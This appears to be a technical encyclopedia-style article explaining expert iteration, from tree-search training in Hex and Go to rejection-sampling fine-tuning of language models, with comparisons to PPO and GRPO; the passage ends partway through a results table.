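# Expert iteration for language models, and its relation to iterated amplification when supervision is weak

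## What expert iteration is and where it came from

Expert iteration trains a machine-learning model on improved versions of its own output. The model first attempts a task using extra computation, such as a search through possible moves or many repeated tries. The result is usually better than that of one quick pass, and the model then trains to produce it directly. The cycle repeats with the stronger model, so the same extra computation produces even better results.

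Anthony, Tian and Barber named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. DeepMind independently developed nearly the same procedure for Go. Developers of language models have since adopted it, mostly replacing search with repeated sampling and a filter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a proposal for supervising AI systems on the same cycle.

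### Basic terms

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. In a board game, the input is a position and the outputs are legal moves; for a language model, the input is a prompt and the outputs are pieces of text. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Supervised fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on pairs of an input and a desired output, which someone or something has to supply. Expert iteration combines the two methods. It aims for more reward, but each round trains the policy to imitate examples that the system itself produced.

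A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects an output. It can be an answer key, a proof checker, a set of unit tests, another learned model or a person. In a board game, the rules are the verifier.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples from a model is correct. If a single sample solves a problem with probability p, and the samples are independent, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will solve it at least once in twenty samples about 64% of the time. Repeated sampling is already a crude way to get more out of a model than a single sample gives, if a verifier can pick out the correct one.

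### The 2017 algorithm

Anthony, Tian and Barber started from the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. Their blog post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, compares the two parts of the algorithm to a chess player in slow and fast games. When she has hours to think, she works out which moves succeed in a position. Later, in a blitz game, she can immediately play well in a similar position because the slow study has shaped her intuition.

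The fast part is a neural network, the apprentice, which looks at a position and gives a probability for every move with no lookahead at all. The slow part, the expert, is a tree search that uses the apprentice for guidance. In outline:

```
apprentice = initial network
expert     = tree search that uses the apprentice
repeat:
    positions  = positions from games the apprentice plays against itself
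    data       = each position, with the expert's choice of move there
    apprentice = network trained to imitate the expert on data
    expert     = tree search that uses the new apprentice
```

The last line rebuilds the expert around the new apprentice, so the next round has a better teacher. Without it, this would be ordinary imitation learning, where a network copies a fixed teacher and can at best roughly match it.

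The teacher in Hex is Monte Carlo tree search, a standard technique for game-playing programs. To choose each move, the program runs thousands of simulations from the current position (10,000 in most of these experiments). Each simulation follows the tree of moves explored so far, adds one new position at the bottom, estimates who is winning there, and uses that estimate to update every move along the way. The plain version makes the estimate with a rollout, which plays random moves until the game ends. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it explored most often.

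At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest score. In the version that uses the apprentice the score is

```
r(s,a)/n(s,a)  +  c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a))  +  w·π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)
```

n(s) counts the visits to position s, n(s,a) counts the times the search has tried move a there, r(s,a) is the total reward from those tries, and π(a|s) is the probability that the apprentice gives to the move. The constants c and w set the weights. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the third favours moves to which the apprentice gives a high probability. The third term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the results of the search can eventually outweigh a bad suggestion from the apprentice.

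The apprentice can be trained to copy either the move that the search finally played or the share of visits that each move received. Anthony, Tian and Barber used visit shares, so that the training target reflected how close the choice between two moves was. The two targets gave almost the same error in predicting the search's move (47.0% and 47.7%), but the network trained on visit shares played better by about 50 Elo points. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 50-point lead means winning roughly 57% of games.

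### What governs progress

How much the apprentice improves in each round depends on the expert's lead over the current apprentice, which caps the gain, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. If the expert leads by g Elo points and the new apprentice falls short of the expert by d points, the apprentice improves by g − d points. It therefore improves little when the network is too small to learn the moves of a very deep search, or when the search barely beats the current network, even if the new apprentice copies the search perfectly.

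The shortfall d can be large. Guo and colleagues had earlier trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari games, and it played much worse than the search even with 800,000 example moves. Imitation worked much better in Hex on a 9×9 board. Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a network on 100,000 moves from plain tree search, then added three more batches of 100,000 from positions the network had reached in play. The finished network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, or 54%, which is too close to half over so few games to show that it was stronger than the search. But it needed only one quick evaluation per move, while the search needed 10,000 simulations.

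Then they used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. It ran at half the speed because the network takes time to evaluate, so the natural comparison is with a plain search given twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of its games against the original plain search. The network added around 600 Elo points, while spending the same computing time on more simulations added around 40, which shows why the last line of the loop matters.

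A lead that large shrinks as training continues. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) ran expert iteration on Hex with several kinds of search and measured how much search improved networks from different stages of one training run. Tree search with 800 simulations per move added about 480 Elo points to a network from early in the run, about 240 to one from halfway and about 170 to the final one. Each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect the drop because a search of the same size finds less that is new as the network learns what the search can find.

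The same experiments show that small differences between experts compound during training. When the three searches were used only to choose moves in play, they were fairly close, with the best on average about 85 points ahead of the worst. When each search was the teacher in its own training run, the differences between the resulting networks grew, because each round started with a slightly better or worse apprentice than the same round in the other runs.

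### The Hex results

To test whether search justified the computation it used in training, Anthony, Tian and Barber compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, the network plays games without search, and training then makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. Both methods started from the best network in the imitation experiment, and they measured training time in network evaluations. Over five runs of each method, expert iteration reached stronger play sooner and improved steadily from round to round. Keeping the expert's moves from earlier rounds in the training data helped further.

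The blog post suggests that the gap arises because tree search tests a move against many possible replies, whereas a move that wins in ordinary self-play has beaten only the network's current self and may exploit a weakness that other players do not share. This is plausible, but the post presents it as a belief, without a separate test. The comparison also covers only one game and one variant of REINFORCE, and the starting network had already learned from search, so the result does not establish how policy-gradient training, the family to which REINFORCE belongs, performs in general.

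The full run added a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search combines that estimate with the results of its rollouts. Both the search and the apprentice became clearly stronger than in an equally long run without the value network. Apprentices from late in training, playing without lookahead, also comfortably beat the full-search experts that had taught their predecessors. A single round of imitation could hardly have done that, so this result is probably the work's strongest evidence for repeating the loop.

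The last test was a match against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, with the help of a hand-built theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves. The expert-iteration player had started with only the rules. It won 75.3% of games when each side had 10,000 search iterations, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. It also won 55.6% when it had 0.3 seconds per move and MoHex had four seconds and an endgame solver. The timings depend on the machine, since MoHex runs mainly on the CPU and the neural network on the GPU. MoHex 1.0 was the most recent version available for the test, though stronger ones existed. In the later *Policy Gradient Search* experiments, a player trained from scratch with expert iteration beat MoHex 2.0 on the same board size.

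### AlphaGo Zero and the finished game

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known system of this type. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a network that starts with no knowledge of Go and plays against itself with the help of a tree search. Training teaches the network to predict the moves and winners of those games. The search then uses the updated network to play stronger games, and the process repeats. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and shogi with one architecture (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

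AlphaGo Zero's loop differs from the Hex version in two ways. Its training positions come from games in which the search chooses the moves, whereas Anthony, Tian and Barber let the apprentice play and ran the search on the positions afterwards. AlphaGo Zero also has no rollouts, so the search evaluates each new position using only the network's estimate of who is winning.

That second difference could let a mistake reinforce itself. If the network overrates some formation of stones, the search will steer towards it, and the network will then train on the search's moves. The final result of each game corrects this, because a short piece of code applies the rules and determines the winner without using the network. (In Hex, exactly one side has joined its two edges by the end, so a draw is impossible.) Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, who closely copied AlphaZero's scheme, describe how the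 result enters training. For every position in a finished game, the program stores the share of search visits each move received and the game's final result. The network trains its move probabilities to match the visit shares and its estimate of who will win to match the result. A program that overrates a formation loses games with it, and the next round of training lowers the estimate.

The result is true only in the sense that it records who won that game between those two players. It becomes the label for every position in the game, including those where the eventual loser was ahead. Over many games, these labels average out to the chance of winning under current play, which tends to approach a position's true value as play improves. To save time, the program in the Hex reconstruction resigned positions it estimated to be hopeless in 90% of games. It played the other 10% to the end, and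 those results were used to check its estimates and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be mistaken.

### Amplify, then distil

Expert iteration consists of two steps, amplification and distillation, neither specific to board games. Amplification is any procedure that uses a model many times, or with help, to get better answers than one direct call gives. Distillation trains a model to produce the slower, amplified procedure's answers directly. In Hex and Go, tree search amplifies the model, and training the model to imitate the search's moves distills the result. *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019) describes the expert in this role as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes a policy and returns a better one. Work on language models has kept both steps. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*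 (2026), a planning expert improves decisions in individual situations and an apprentice carries those improvements over to other situations.

Distillation lets a model produce amplified answers with less compute and extend them to similar cases, but it does this for good and bad answers alike. Any gain in correctness therefore has to come from amplification. In board games, the rules let a program look ahead exactly, and the results of finished games correct its estimates. A language model answering a question in history or law usually has neither. Twenty samples from it all come from the same policy, so training on all of them equally would, on average, leave the policy unchanged. A verifier, where one exists, can identify the better samples. Christiano's scheme has no outside reward, so the better answer has to come from a person who splits the question into easier parts for copies of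 the model to work on. The question in each case is what makes the amplified answers better than the model's own.

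## How to run expert iteration on a language model

For a language model, with repeated sampling in place of the tree search, the loop usually looks like this:

```
current = base model
repeat:
    for each problem x:
        draw K outputs from current
        keep the outputs that the verifier accepts
        remove near-duplicates
        keep at most C of the rest
    current = model fine-tuned on everything kept
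```

Practitioners call the sampling and discarding "rejection sampling", and a single pass through the loop "rejection-sampling fine-tuning".

### Problems and samples

A problem is useful if the model solves it sometimes but not always. A problem it never solves adds nothing to the training data, and one it always solves adds only examples of what the model already knows. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the loop called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Success rates rose at every level of difficulty, but rose most on problems that the starting model had solved 25% to 75% of the time. One round on only 1,000 questions brought a large gain. Using 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than using 2,000, but this may be noise, since the runs were too expensive to repeat.

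Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At zero the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so K samples would be K copies of one answer. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, with 32 samples per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, a set of programming tasks. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also used 0.7 for Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 33-billion-parameter model and 100 samples per question, raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced the average number of correct solutions per question from 88.7 to 82.4 but increased the number of different correct solutions from 2.78 to 4.77.

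*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported a conflicting result. It took one zero-temperature answer per question and found that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 instead made the final model worse. More of the accepted answers then came from bad reasoning, and on addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless. The model, GPT-J, was weak even for its time, so more of its correct answers may have been luck. That would reconcile the results, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

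Yuan and colleagues also varied K from 1 to 100. With three samples per question, the model already scored about 2 points higher than with fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone. More samples usually helped, but each doubling helped less because new samples increasingly repeat old ones. A 7-billion-parameter model produced 1.44 different solutions per question at K = 3, 2.93 at K = 25 and 5.25 at K = 100.

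The samples need not be independent, since each can be a repair of the one before. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. The model makes one attempt per problem, then compiles and repairs it up to eight times (16 in the last round of expert iteration). Over three rounds of expert iteration, 4,960 of 12,225 such sequences of attempts and repairs passed. *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses repairs in the same way to train a model that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. As the prover gets better at repair, the proofs that still fail change, so it needs fresh repair examples of its own. The training data mix these with problems solved at the first attempt, so that the model keeps practising both repairs and first attempts.

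### Checking the samples

*Dockerless* (2026) measured how much the check matters, using 16,000 attempts at software tasks that were collected without setting up a working environment for each project. Fine-tuning on all of them did not improve the starting model on any of three benchmarks. The model scored 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, when fine-tuned on the 4,000 attempts that a learned verifier ranked highest, and 58.2% when fine-tuned on 4,000 picked at random. On a multilingual set, the scores were 47.7% with the verifier's selection and 44.3% with the random one.

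An answer key checks only the final answer. If a model guesses blindly 32 times at a question with five options, an average of 6.4 samples will be accepted, all with worthless reasoning. Developers therefore add conditions. Yuan and colleagues discarded solutions that contained a wrong calculation, even if the final answer was right. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system that answers questions about weather data, keeps a run only if the answer gets full credit and a server record shows that the model called the tool the question needs. A run still qualifies if the model made an error in its own code and then fixed it.

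### Duplicates and the cap

Correct samples are often the same solution in slightly different words. Yuan and colleagues reduced each solution to its list of equations and kept one solution per list. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 100 samples gave 53.3 correct solutions per question but only 5.25 distinct ones. Training on only the distinct solutions took much less time and gave about the same accuracy as training on all the correct ones, with slightly higher accuracy in three of four models.

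A lack of variety also explains why the 33-billion-parameter model, the largest, gained nothing from training on its own solutions (54.5%, against 54.6% with human solutions alone), even though it found more correct solutions than the smaller models. It had largely memorised the training questions and kept solving them in the same way. Pooling solutions from several models helped at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3% with pooled solutions, compared with 41.7% on its own samples and 35.9% on human solutions, but some of the pooled solutions came from larger models, so this was no longer pure self-improvement.

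Removing duplicates does not stop easy problems from dominating the data. Suppose that K = 32 and that the model solves three problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.01. The expected number of correct samples is Kp, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^32. If all the correct samples differ, the data divide as follows:

| Success rate p | Expected correct samples | Chance of at least one | Share of data, no cap | Share, cap of 10 | Share, cap of 2 |
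|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28.8 | nearly 100% | 81% | 60% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 99.9% | 18% | 38% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 27.5% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

Without a cap on correct samples per problem, the problem that the model can already solve supplies four-fifths of the training data. Singh and colleagues set a cap of 10 for this reason. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two, preferring runs with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Another option, described in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), is to raise the proportion of successful solutions to harder questions. None of these methods helps when the hardest problem has no correct sample, which happens in 72.5% of rounds. A 95% chance of solving that problem at least once would take about 300 samples.

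### Fine-tuning and starting again

Fine-tuning then uses the problem as input and the accepted output as the target. Singh and colleagues kept a few worked examples in the input during training, as they had during sampling. Zelikman and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 60.9% to 68.8%.

Each new round can start from the original base model or from the latest one. If training restarts from the base model, the latest model only supplies data, so its habits carry over only if they appear in the samples. In Singh and colleagues' programming experiments, both choices gave similar scores on APPS, the source of the training problems, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate test. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that starting from an already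 fine-tuned model reached on average 96% of the performance of starting from the base model. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) restarts only at the end, when a fresh model trains on the best samples collected by the preceding round. These results favour restarting, particularly where the model must also do well on tasks outside the training set, but continuing from the latest model can work too, as ProofOptimizer (below) shows.

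There is less evidence on whether to keep data from earlier rounds, which adds variety but comes from a weaker model. STaR and ReST-EM build a new dataset each round. In Hex, keeping the expert's earlier moves helped. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains agents to handle input that arrives while they work, pooled data from both rounds because so few episodes passed the filter (221 of 1,320 in the first round and 291 of 2,640 across both). The second-round model did better than the comparable first-round model on streaming tasks and worse on turn-based ones, but the error ranges overlap, and the paper has no comparison with a model trained without the old episodes.

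Repeating the loop can work better than drawing more samples in a single round. Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% with three ordinary rounds, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many solutions per MATH problem. The difference is small, but it suggests that samples from the improved model were more useful for training than extra samples from the base model.

### The gradient

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives output y to problem x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 otherwise. The aim is to raise the average success rate:

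```
J(θ) = average over x of  Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y)
```

Suppose the model at the start of round k has parameters θ_k, and write π_k for its policy and p_k(x) for its success rate on x. Filtering its samples leaves outputs with the distribution

```
q(y|x) = π_k(y|x) · r(x,y) / p_k(x)
```

Wrong outputs now have probability zero, and correct ones keep their relative proportions. This is the training target. If the data include every accepted sample, with no cap and no removal of duplicates, fine-tuning maximises on average

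```
F(θ) = average over x of  Σ_y π_k(y|x) · r(x,y) · log π_θ(y|x)
```

To compare this with policy-gradient training, take the gradients, using the identity ∇π = π·∇log π:

```
∇J(θ) = average over x of  Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)
∇F(θ) = average over x of  Σ_y π_k(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)
```

The only difference is which policy weights the samples. When fine-tuning begins at θ = θ_k, the policies are the same, so the first step of expert iteration is, on average, exactly a step of the plain policy gradient. In practice the match is less exact, because a cap changes the weights of the problems, and restarting from the base model means that later rounds no longer begin at θ_k.

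After that first step, a policy-gradient method draws new samples from the updated model, whereas expert iteration takes many more steps on the old ones. Singh and colleagues chose fixed samples because constantly resampling from a large model takes a lot of compute. However, as the model changes, the fixed samples become less representative of what it would now produce.

The methods also treat failures differently. A failed sample has r = 0 and drops out of both formulas, but most practical policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the reward. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, draws a group of samples for each problem and subtracts the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 samples are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct samples count +0.75 and failures −0.25, before rescaling by the spread of the rewards. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the expected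 first step, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples. But in any given batch, policy-gradient training with a baseline lowers the probability of the model's specific mistakes, while expert iteration discards them.

Failed attempts can still be useful in supervised training. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) kept failed coding runs in the data, used another language model to find the erroneous steps, and trained only on the remaining steps. The erroneous steps stayed in the context, so the model could learn to recover from them without learning to make them. This method improved the share of solved issues on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when failed runs were excluded. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined wrong attempts to correct ones, with a prompt to reflect in between, and consistently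 beat ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics.

### The expectation-maximisation reading

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. EM alternates between using the current model to estimate the hidden part (the E-step) and refitting the model to that estimate (the M-step). Here, the hidden part is the language model's output, and the observed part is that the answer was correct.

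With 0/1 rewards the argument is short. Let KL(q‖π) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly π matches q and is zero when they are equal. For any distribution q that gives probability only to correct outputs, the success rate p_θ(x) satisfies

```
log p_θ(x)  ≥  −KL( q(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x) )
```

The E-step sets q to the filtered distribution from above, which makes the two sides equal for the current model. The M-step adjusts θ to reduce the divergence by fine-tuning on the filtered samples. This raises the right-hand side above the old value of log p, and the new log p must be at least as high as the new right-hand side.

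To hold on average over problems, the guarantee needs enough samples to represent q and a fine-tuned model that fits them at least as well as the model that produced them. It gives every solved problem equal weight, because q sums to 1 for each. Pooling all accepted samples instead weights each problem by its success rate, which is why the easiest problem supplied 81% of the data in the example. Pooling also has a guarantee, because log z ≤ z − 1 implies that J rises by at least as much as F. This guarantee applies to the average success rate, whereas the one for equal weights applies to the average log success rate, where a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. A cap moves training towards equal weights.

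Neither guarantee applies to new problems. If fine-tuning could match q perfectly, then after one round the model would solve every training problem for which it had found a correct answer, but so would a lookup table that is useless on any other problem. Singh and colleagues saw part of this gap between training and new problems on APPS, where training accuracy kept rising while test accuracy fell in the second round.

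### From STaR to ReST-EM

Datasets of questions and answers were common in 2022, but few included the reasoning in between. Zelikman and colleagues developed STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) to address this shortage. They put about ten worked examples in GPT-J's prompt, had the model write reasoning and an answer for each question, and fine-tuned the original model on the responses whose answers were correct. They cite the Hex work as an inspiration, with the answer key in the role of the expert.

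This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, so STaR adds a step called rationalization. When the model fails a problem, it gets the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write reasoning that leads to it. The model succeeds much more often this way because it samples reasoning from a distribution conditioned on the answer. STaR then adds the successful reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

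Hints made a large difference on addition problems. With them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once. Without them, it mostly had to master each length before learning the next. On CommonsenseQA, STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. When fine-tuned to give answers directly, GPT-J reached 60.0% and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where accuracy was 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them.

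A model that is shown the correct answer can justify it with bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues tried this method, called rationalization, in preliminary experiments and found many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, so they left it out. Showing the answer also isn't enough to help a model that starts too weak. GPT-2 failed to start improving even on addition.

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues simplified the method to a single round with many samples and no hints, and added the accepted solutions to the human-written ones. That year Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) and applied it to machine translation, where quality is a matter of degree. As Singh and colleagues describe it, ReST scores each batch of samples with a graded reward and fine-tunes on the batch several times, raising the minimum score each time. It also mixes in human-written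 data and continues training from the latest model.

ReST-EM is a simpler version of ReST for tasks where answers score either 0 for wrong or 1 for right, so any threshold between the two selects the same samples. It drops the human-written data and restarts training from the base model each round. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the larger one, and both gained more than they did from training on human solutions. Part of this advantage came from having several solutions per problem, so Singh and colleagues also compared one human solution with one randomly chosen model solution for each of about 5,000 questions. Training on the model's solutions still worked better, and they suspect this is because a model learns more easily from text similar to its own.

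### Recent uses

Some recent systems get most of their improvement from reinforcement learning, then use rejection sampling to transfer it to a fresh model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model with a small round of supervised fine-tuning and a long stage of reinforcement learning, then sampled several responses per prompt and kept the correct ones. Where rules could not check an answer, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions, fine-tuned a fresh model on the whole set, and ran a final stage of reinforcement learning.

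According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), this fine-tuning restarted from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. If so, the examples transferred the results of the earlier training very well. The model scored 74.0% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, before this stage and 78.1% after it. Its score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, but DeepSeek attributes that gain to the added general and software-engineering data, so it is little evidence about the effect of rejection sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe.

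*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a model that reasons about images and physical actions, describes a similar stage. Its developers drew four samples per question from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. They kept samples that had correct answers and reasoning that another language model judged sound, and they favoured questions on which the kept samples agreed. About a million examples remained. The developers combined these with ordinary question-and-answer data and used them to train the clean pretrained model, because the outputs of the model from reinforcement learning had become narrow. They report that one cycle was enough before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

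ProofOptimizer uses the loop for several rounds as a source of improvement in its own right. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, wanted a model that shortens Lean proofs, which automated provers often make needlessly long. No collection of long proofs with shorter versions existed, but Lean can check whether a shortened proof is still valid, and a program can count its length. Starting with 145,000 machine-written proofs, each round works as follows:

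1. The model proposes four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes a training example if it is at least 20% shorter than the input.
3. The latest model trains on these examples, and the shortest proofs found so far become the inputs for the next round.

From the second round on, the training data also pair each original proof with its latest shortened version, so the examples include larger reductions than the model made in any single step. On proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics, the average reduction from one attempt rose from 17.6% to 33.4%, 45.1% and 49.0% over three rounds. The reduction from the best of 32 attempts rose from 56.2% to 72.3%. On the much longer proofs for PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems, the reduction from one attempt rose only from 3.9% to 8.2%. Switching to policy-gradient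 training after two rounds increased the reduction from single attempts but made the attempts less varied.

The trained model can then take its shortest valid proof and try to shorten it again, without further training. After eight such passes, the average miniF2F proof had shrunk from 334 tokens to 75. The first six passes used 64 samples per proof, and the last two used 1,024.

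## What more rounds add, and when policy-gradient training does better

ProofOptimizer used expert iteration, then policy-gradient training. Experiments comparing the two methods on the same problems have given conflicting results about which produces the better model. Researchers disagree about whether either method lets a model solve anything it could not solve before.

### Expert iteration against PPO

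In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 on GSM8K math word problems, starting with a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 answers per question, removed duplicates and restarted training from the pretrained model. PPO sampled four answers per question and continued training the fine-tuned model. Both methods used a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Greedy accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right with one zero-temperature answer to each.

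| Training | Greedy accuracy, 7B | Greedy accuracy, 13B | Pass@96, 7B | Pass@96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |

Expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, but both took about a day because PPO needs more memory and so generates samples more slowly. Expert iteration probably didn't need that many samples. In runs without human solutions, drawing 4 samples per question instead of 96 lowered accuracy by only a few points and reduced the total number of samples to about the same as PPO's.

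The gains from expert iteration stopped after two rounds. When training started from the pretrained model, with two worked examples in the prompt, they lasted about four rounds. In that setting, PPO slightly beat expert iteration on GSM8K, by 32% to 31% for the smaller model and 41% to 40% for the larger. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration led by 58% to 44% and 69% to 51%. The ranking therefore depended on the dataset and the starting model.

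Havrilla and colleagues attribute the plateau to limited exploration, because the model learns from solutions close to those it already produces, whichever algorithm trains it. PPO reached its best accuracy after only about 60,000 samples. Partial credit for intermediate steps did not help, and a learned reward model helped PPO only slightly. Most models of the same size also had similar pass@96. The smaller model's pass@96 appeared to rise from 72% to 80%, but half of that gain disappears when the baseline is a model with half as much fine-tuning on human solutions, which scored 76%. The longer fine-tuning had reduced the variety of solutions, and expert iteration partly restored it.

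One result fits this explanation less well. Starting the model partway through a human solution and gradually removing the given steps did no better than ordinary PPO, though it should have helped if the difficulty is finding correct solutions. However, the model had already trained on those human solutions, so the given steps may have added little.

### The opposite result on small models

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found that expert iteration consistently trailed PPO. They pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and sets of worked problems, then trained them on GSM8K. Each problem set used either ordinary language or one of two styles of Python code, so an answer's format showed which pretraining data it resembled. Expert iteration used 64 samples per problem, removed duplicates and restarted from the base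 model each round. One 150-million-parameter model reached 60% with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

PPO's largest gain came during the first pass through the questions, when the model stopped using all but one format. Expert iteration changed the mix of formats only slightly. PPO usually settled on the most accurate format, but in one run it settled on the less accurate of two, which hurt its accuracy.

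Zhao and colleagues suspect restarting from the base model slows the shift. But restarts alone can't explain the disagreement, because Havrilla and colleagues also restarted each round and considered this crucial to their best results.

The number of times each method samples from an updated model may matter more. Suppose a model uses two formats equally often and is right 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Filtering leaves twice as many examples of the better format. If each new model matches its filtered data exactly, the ratio grows to 4 to 1 after the second round and 8 to 1 after the third. A short fine-tuning run from the base model will not match the data exactly, so the real shift is slower. Zhao and colleagues ran PPO through the training questions ten times, with fresh samples for every 64 questions, so it updated the sampling model roughly a thousand times, compared with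 at most three for expert iteration. In the Llama experiments, PPO had updated its sampling model only about 60 times when it reached its best accuracy.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues also penalised PPO less than Havrilla and colleagues did for drifting from its starting model. They used a coefficient of 0.001 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this drift, while Havrilla and colleagues used 0.05. Coefficients from different software are only roughly comparable, but a fifty-fold difference is large. Expert iteration, however, trained for less time in *Echo Chamber*, with two passes over each round's data instead of four.

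Unlike expert iteration, PPO also trains on failed samples. Havrilla and colleagues tested part of this difference by having PPO keep only the highest-reward samples from each group, which made its data more like expert iteration's. Most of these filtered versions did worse than ordinary PPO. But failed samples did not help when the training data only labelled solution steps good or bad. That method reached 45% and 51%, below expert iteration at both model sizes.

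Neither team varied all these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. Plausibly, policy-gradient training has the advantage when the starting model mixes good and bad approaches and training can keep drawing fresh samples, while expert iteration competes well when the starting model already answers consistently. SVAMP is an exception, because expert iteration did better there when starting from a pretrained model.

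### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it solves the same ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to distinguish the two. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts. They tested models trained with policy gradients on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

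They also followed one training run of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
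| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

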